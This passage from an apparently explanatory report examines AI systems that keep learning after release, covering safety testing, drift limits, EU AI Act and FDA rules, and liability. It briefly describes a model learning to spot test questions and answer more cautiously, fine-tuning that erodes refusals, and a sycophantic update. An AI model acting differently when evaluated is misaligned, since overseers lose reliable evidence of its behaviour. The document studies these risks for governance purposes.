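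The Initiative says such results have a half-life and wants reports to state how long they remain valid. But a half-life implies steady decay, and safety can also decline suddenly, as it did around round 60 for Shao and colleagues' customer service agent. An expiry date based on that agent's first 50 rounds could easily have been too late.

### Why can't developers test the whole deployment in advance?

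A developer could put CodeBot through six months of simulated use before release. With an update every five hours, the simulation would include about 876 updates but cover only one possible history. The order of the data can matter a great deal, as it did in Bach and colleagues' experiments, and just 20 batches can arrive in about 2.4 × 10^18 different orders.

The data also depends on how the system behaves. If CodeBot starts to suggest shorter functions, programmers will ask different follow-up questions, and CodeBot will learn from those. Chan calls this auto-induced distribution shift. A simulation also can't include a programming library that nobody has written yet. Simulated use can still reveal faults that appear in most histories, such as a growing tendency to agree with users, but a good result doesn't show that the real history will be safe.

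The alternative is to test every version as it appears, but Chan considers current safety tests too expensive for that. In a 2025 talk, Chan imagined every Fortune 500 company having its own model that updates every minute. This would create 720,000 versions a day, and testing them at even $10 each would cost $7.2 million a day.

### Which remedies exist already?

Most of the remedies are still proposals, at least for general-purpose systems.

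| Remedy | What exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated testing | Cursor tests new versions of Composer on coding tasks | Cheap safety tests that a learning model cannot adapt to |
| Limits on drift | Limits on error rates for narrow systems | An agreed measure of drift for a general assistant |
| Update logs | Developers' own training records | A legal duty to log what a model learned in use |
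| Internal checks | Research that compares a model before and after short training runs | Tools that follow a safety mechanism through thousands of updates |
| Continuous certification | No working scheme for general assistants | Regulators who can monitor a model's behaviour in real time |

A model can adapt to tests it takes repeatedly. Chan warns that this is especially likely if test questions arrive in the same way as ordinary requests, because the model then learns from them. It might also learn to recognise formal, systematic questions and respond to them more cautiously. Testing a frozen copy keeps the questions out of the training data. But scores still become less informative if the developer keeps using the same questions to choose between versions, so the developer also needs fresh questions.

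Chan suggests two checks that need fewer resources: probes and metamorphic testing. Probes are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, and they can perform about as well as classifiers built from language models. Metamorphic testing checks that an answer stays the same after a change to the request that shouldn't affect it. For example, if CodeBot refuses to write ransomware in Python, it should also refuse in Java. The tester doesn't need a list of correct answers, which helps when the correct answers change over time. However, a model that wrote the ransomware in both languages would pass, so metamorphic testing can only supplement ordinary safety tests.

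The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes requiring a model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and testing it again if it exceeds that limit. Choosing what to measure is difficult. The distance between weights is easy to calculate, but a small change in the wrong direction can weaken refusals while a larger change in another direction leaves them intact. Distance in behaviour is more informative, but measuring it requires the same expensive tests as a new evaluation.

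**Update logs** are probably the easiest remedy to introduce, because developers already handle the training data. They would help investigators find when a fault began. However, they show what went into an update but not what the model learned from it, and they could contain users' private conversations.

The EU has taken a step towards access to such records. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, makes the European Commission's AI Office the supervisor of most general assistants whose developer also built the underlying model. The office can order a company to give access to its system and keep the data needed for an investigation. This power applies to particular cases and does not require companies to log every update.

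**Internal checks.** A developer could check whether the mechanism behind a model's refusals is still there, instead of testing whether the model still refuses harmful requests. If researchers had found 50 features that produce refusals, software could check those 50 after every batch of updates. The Initiative hopes this would be cheaper than testing behaviour and reveal damage earlier.

The early warning from Wang and colleagues' "toxic persona" feature supports this hope. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results are a reason for caution, because a check based only on whether an internal direction was preserved would have ranked the less safe version of Mistral higher.

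### What EU law allows a learning system to change

The AI Act sets its strictest rules for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education, critical infrastructure and medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets requirements for accuracy, data and human oversight, among others. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*).

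Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Under Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, the first conformity assessment must also have covered these changes.

Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a learning system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers must remove this risk or reduce it as far as possible. For example, if a hiring tool shortlists few older applicants, the employer hires few of them, and the next round of training data contains few examples of older people who did the job well.

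The 2026 amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance, with a template, on how providers should plan their monitoring after release.

Systems already on the market before these dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The amendment does not specify whether enough continual learning would eventually count as a design change. For example, a hiring tool released in November 2027 might change its weights every night without anyone changing its design.

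### A permitted change and one that needs new review

Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Suppose the provider's assessment includes a plan to retrain the tool every month on the last twelve months of applications. The plan requires the tool to be at least 85 percent accurate and to shortlist equally qualified men and women at rates no more than 4 percentage points apart.

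In March, retraining produces a version with 87 percent accuracy and a gap of 3 points. The provider planned this kind of change and the result is within the limits, so the provider can release the new version without another assessment. In April, retraining produces a version with a gap of 7 points. This is outside the plan, so the provider should discard that version or have it assessed.

The retailer then starts using the tool to choose employees for promotion, and adds attendance records and a feature that analyses videos. Schnurr thinks such changes would probably count as a substantial modification, because they give the tool a different purpose, new kinds of data and new functions. The tool would need a new assessment even if it stayed within both numerical limits.

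Many real changes are less clear. The retailer might use the tool for all its jobs instead of only entry-level ones, or lower the score needed for the shortlist. The provider might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. Schnurr recommends that the Commission publish examples of changes that do and don't need review. The Commission was still preparing its guidance on the subject in June 2026.

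A provider can't know in advance what a learning system will learn from each update, so in practice it can plan only the method and the limits. This gives the provider a reason to make the plan as broad as possible to avoid later reviews. Schnurr also sees a risk that many small updates, each permitted, could together amount to a substantial modification. He suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks for such accumulation, though he wants routine updates to stay exempt and warns about the added burden. His paper belongs to a series that received support or comments from companies including Apple and Microsoft. These companies would benefit from lighter rules, but the periodic checks would restrict them.

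A permitted update to one system can also cause problems in another that nobody changed. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI tool to estimate the risk of surgery and a second to monitor patients afterwards. The second tool sets its alarms according to the first tool's estimate. Suppose it uses more sensitive alarms for patients whose estimated risk is above 10 percent. If a planned update makes the first tool more accurate and lowers a patient's estimate from 12 to 9 percent, that patient gets less sensitive alarms. The hospital chose the 10 percent threshold using the old estimates, so the threshold may no longer suit the new ones. Assessing each tool separately could miss this problem.

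The law is also unclear about testing an update on a few users before full release, as part of an update gate. The AI Act exempts testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, which has a separate procedure for high-risk systems. Schnurr points out that comparing a new version with the current one in a live service might count as research or as deployment of a modified system.

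### How the US handles planned changes to medical devices

Since December 2022, US law has also allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with a medical device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new submission for each one.

The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024. It recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, assess their benefits and risks, and explain how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, and test and release each change. A plan can cover changes that software makes automatically, but the FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, which rules out a plan to learn whatever is useful.

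For example, a plan might let a manufacturer retrain a tool that detects strokes to also work with images from a new scanner. Diagnosing tumours would be a new use and require a new submission.

Both the EU and US approaches suit narrow tools, whose errors people can define and count. They would be much harder to apply to CodeBot, whose developer could not list every possible harm in advance. General-purpose assistants also usually have no conformity assessment that describes their intended purpose, so, as Schnurr notes, there is no assessed version to compare a change with.

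### Why training compute is a poor guide

Lawmakers have often relied on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, to regulate general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 also uses a compute threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on these legal thresholds, but the company's separate Preparedness Framework does not.

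A learning system can change a great deal with very little compute. Guo and colleagues broke most of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals with five passes through 100 harmless examples. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight for each token. If the examples averaged 300 tokens, the training took about

6 × 8 billion × 150,000 ≈ 7 × 10^15 operations

This is less than a billionth of the EU threshold. A regulator could add up the compute from every update, but the total would not show whether the updates had taught a model Italian or made it write malware when asked.

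Small models can also gain abilities that their size would not suggest. An opinion article in Mint (2026), an Indian newspaper, cites an experiment in which a model with one billion weights trained on notes it had written for itself. Its score on a puzzle test rose from zero to over 70 percent. The result shows why a threshold based on the original training could miss important changes, although success on one set of puzzles doesn't make a model dangerous.

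Rules based on a single release can also miss what a model learns later. Wilf-Townsend points out that if each user's model learns separately, there will be at least as many models as users. An audit of the original model might show that it can't help with biological weapons, but miss what a pharmaceutical company's copy has learned since. Inspecting every copy could invade users' privacy.

Some writers therefore prefer to regulate AI companies' practices instead of individual models. Wilf-Townsend warns that continual learning could weaken this approach too, because important changes may happen after the developer has finished its work. How serious this is depends on who runs the updates. If CodeBot's developer trains every version on its own computers, a regulator can inspect its tests, records and rules for releasing updates. But if customers train copies on their own computers, the developer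 may not know what has changed.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI suggest monitoring models after release, but say that much depends on how continual learning works in practice (*Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, 2026). They would keep rules for individual models and add rules for the companies and systems around them.

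### Who is liable when a customer's data changed the model?

Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a developer that trains a model not to discriminate by race. A software company adapts the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent uses the adapted version at work. Over time, the agent unintentionally teaches it to discriminate against clients.

There is a case for holding each of them responsible. The agent caused the change, but probably had no way to notice it. The developer knows most about how models go wrong, but may never have seen the agent's data. The software company chose to sell a learning system to insurers, and is arguably in the best position to test it for discrimination in insurance.

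Under the AI Act, a business that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. The 2026 amendment lets authorities fine companies that fail to cooperate. It is less clear whether changing a system only by using it counts as a substantial modification. The Act also doesn't specify who must compensate the clients.

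Another EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive, covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. However, it provides compensation only for injury and some kinds of damage to property and data, so the insurance clients would have to rely on other laws if discrimination were the only harm.

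The article in Mint proposes a simpler rule based on electricity supply. An electricity company is responsible for the supply up to a customer's meter, and the household for its own wiring and appliances. Similarly, a developer would have to build safeguards that withstand later learning, but would not be liable for what customers then taught the model. A business that used a learning model would be liable for any resulting harm, however careful it had been.

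This would give businesses a strong reason to be cautious, but the comparison has a weakness. An electricity company doesn't design the household's wiring, whereas an AI developer designs the process by which the model learns, and may run every update itself. The rule also assumes that developers can build lasting safeguards, and nobody has yet shown that safeguards can survive a long series of updates. Until someone does, it seems fairer to make liability depend on control. A developer that chooses the update method and tests each version should bear more of the cost than one that sold a copy and had no further involvement with it.

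Good records would help courts apply such a rule. If the software company had saved the original model and logged every update, investigators could repeat the training without the agent's data. If the discrimination disappeared, that would be evidence that the agent's data had caused it. Investigators would need to repeat the retraining several times, because training is partly random.

### Is it safer to keep systems frozen?

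*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that a fixed system is not a safe default. The world changes, partly in response to the system itself, people change what they want from the system, and it meets situations its training never covered. A system that can't adapt will either get worse, perhaps dangerously, or need people to step in. In the paper's simulation of a pendulum whose joint rusts, a fixed controller fails as friction builds up, while one that keeps learning maintains its performance.

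They limit their claim to systems that still receive a trustworthy measure of success after release. Their examples include Cursor's Tab model, which handles over 400 million requests a day. Learning from users' reactions let it show 21 percent fewer suggestions and raised the acceptance rate by 28 percent. The ride company Lyft used online learning to match drivers with passengers, which added more than $30 million a year in revenue.

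These results show that learning after release can be valuable, but they measure commercial performance, not whether a system kept a safety constraint. Before the full launch, Lyft compared the old and new methods by switching between them in live service. Behdin and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback version in case a learning system behaves unexpectedly.

On safety, Behdin and colleagues add that rules change often, and that a system that keeps learning might adapt to a new one without a developer having to train a new model from scratch. This is an advantage over a system that is never updated, but a developer can also fine-tune a copy of the current model, test it and release it. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate way to adapt. They object that people decide when and how it happens, which limits the system to what those people know. But a developer may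 want people to keep making those decisions when a safety constraint is involved.

Scheduled releases can also provide much of the benefit of continual updates. Suppose CodeBot's error rate rises by one percentage point for every month since its last update. Without updates, it would average 6 extra points over its first year. Monthly releases would cut this average to 0.5 points, removing over 90 percent of the extra errors. Weekly releases would cut it to about 0.12 points, and updates every five hours would bring it almost to zero. A week of testing before each release would add only about 0.23 points.

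Separate versions also make mistakes easier to reverse. When the GPT-4o update made ChatGPT sycophantic, OpenAI could restore the previous version in about a day.

The strength of each side's case therefore depends on how fast the world changes and how much harm a bad update could do. If CodeBot's error rate rose by one percentage point a day, monthly releases would leave it 15 points higher on average. Its developer could handle some urgent changes without updating the weights, for example by adding a new attack to a filter or a new library's documentation to CodeBot's memory. For software that writes code for banks and hospitals, frequent tested releases combined with such fixes look safer than unsupervised learning. Behdin and colleagues' argument is stronger for a robot exploring another planet, where conditions may be unfamiliar to everyone and waiting for engineers on Earth to train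 and test a new version could be dangerous.
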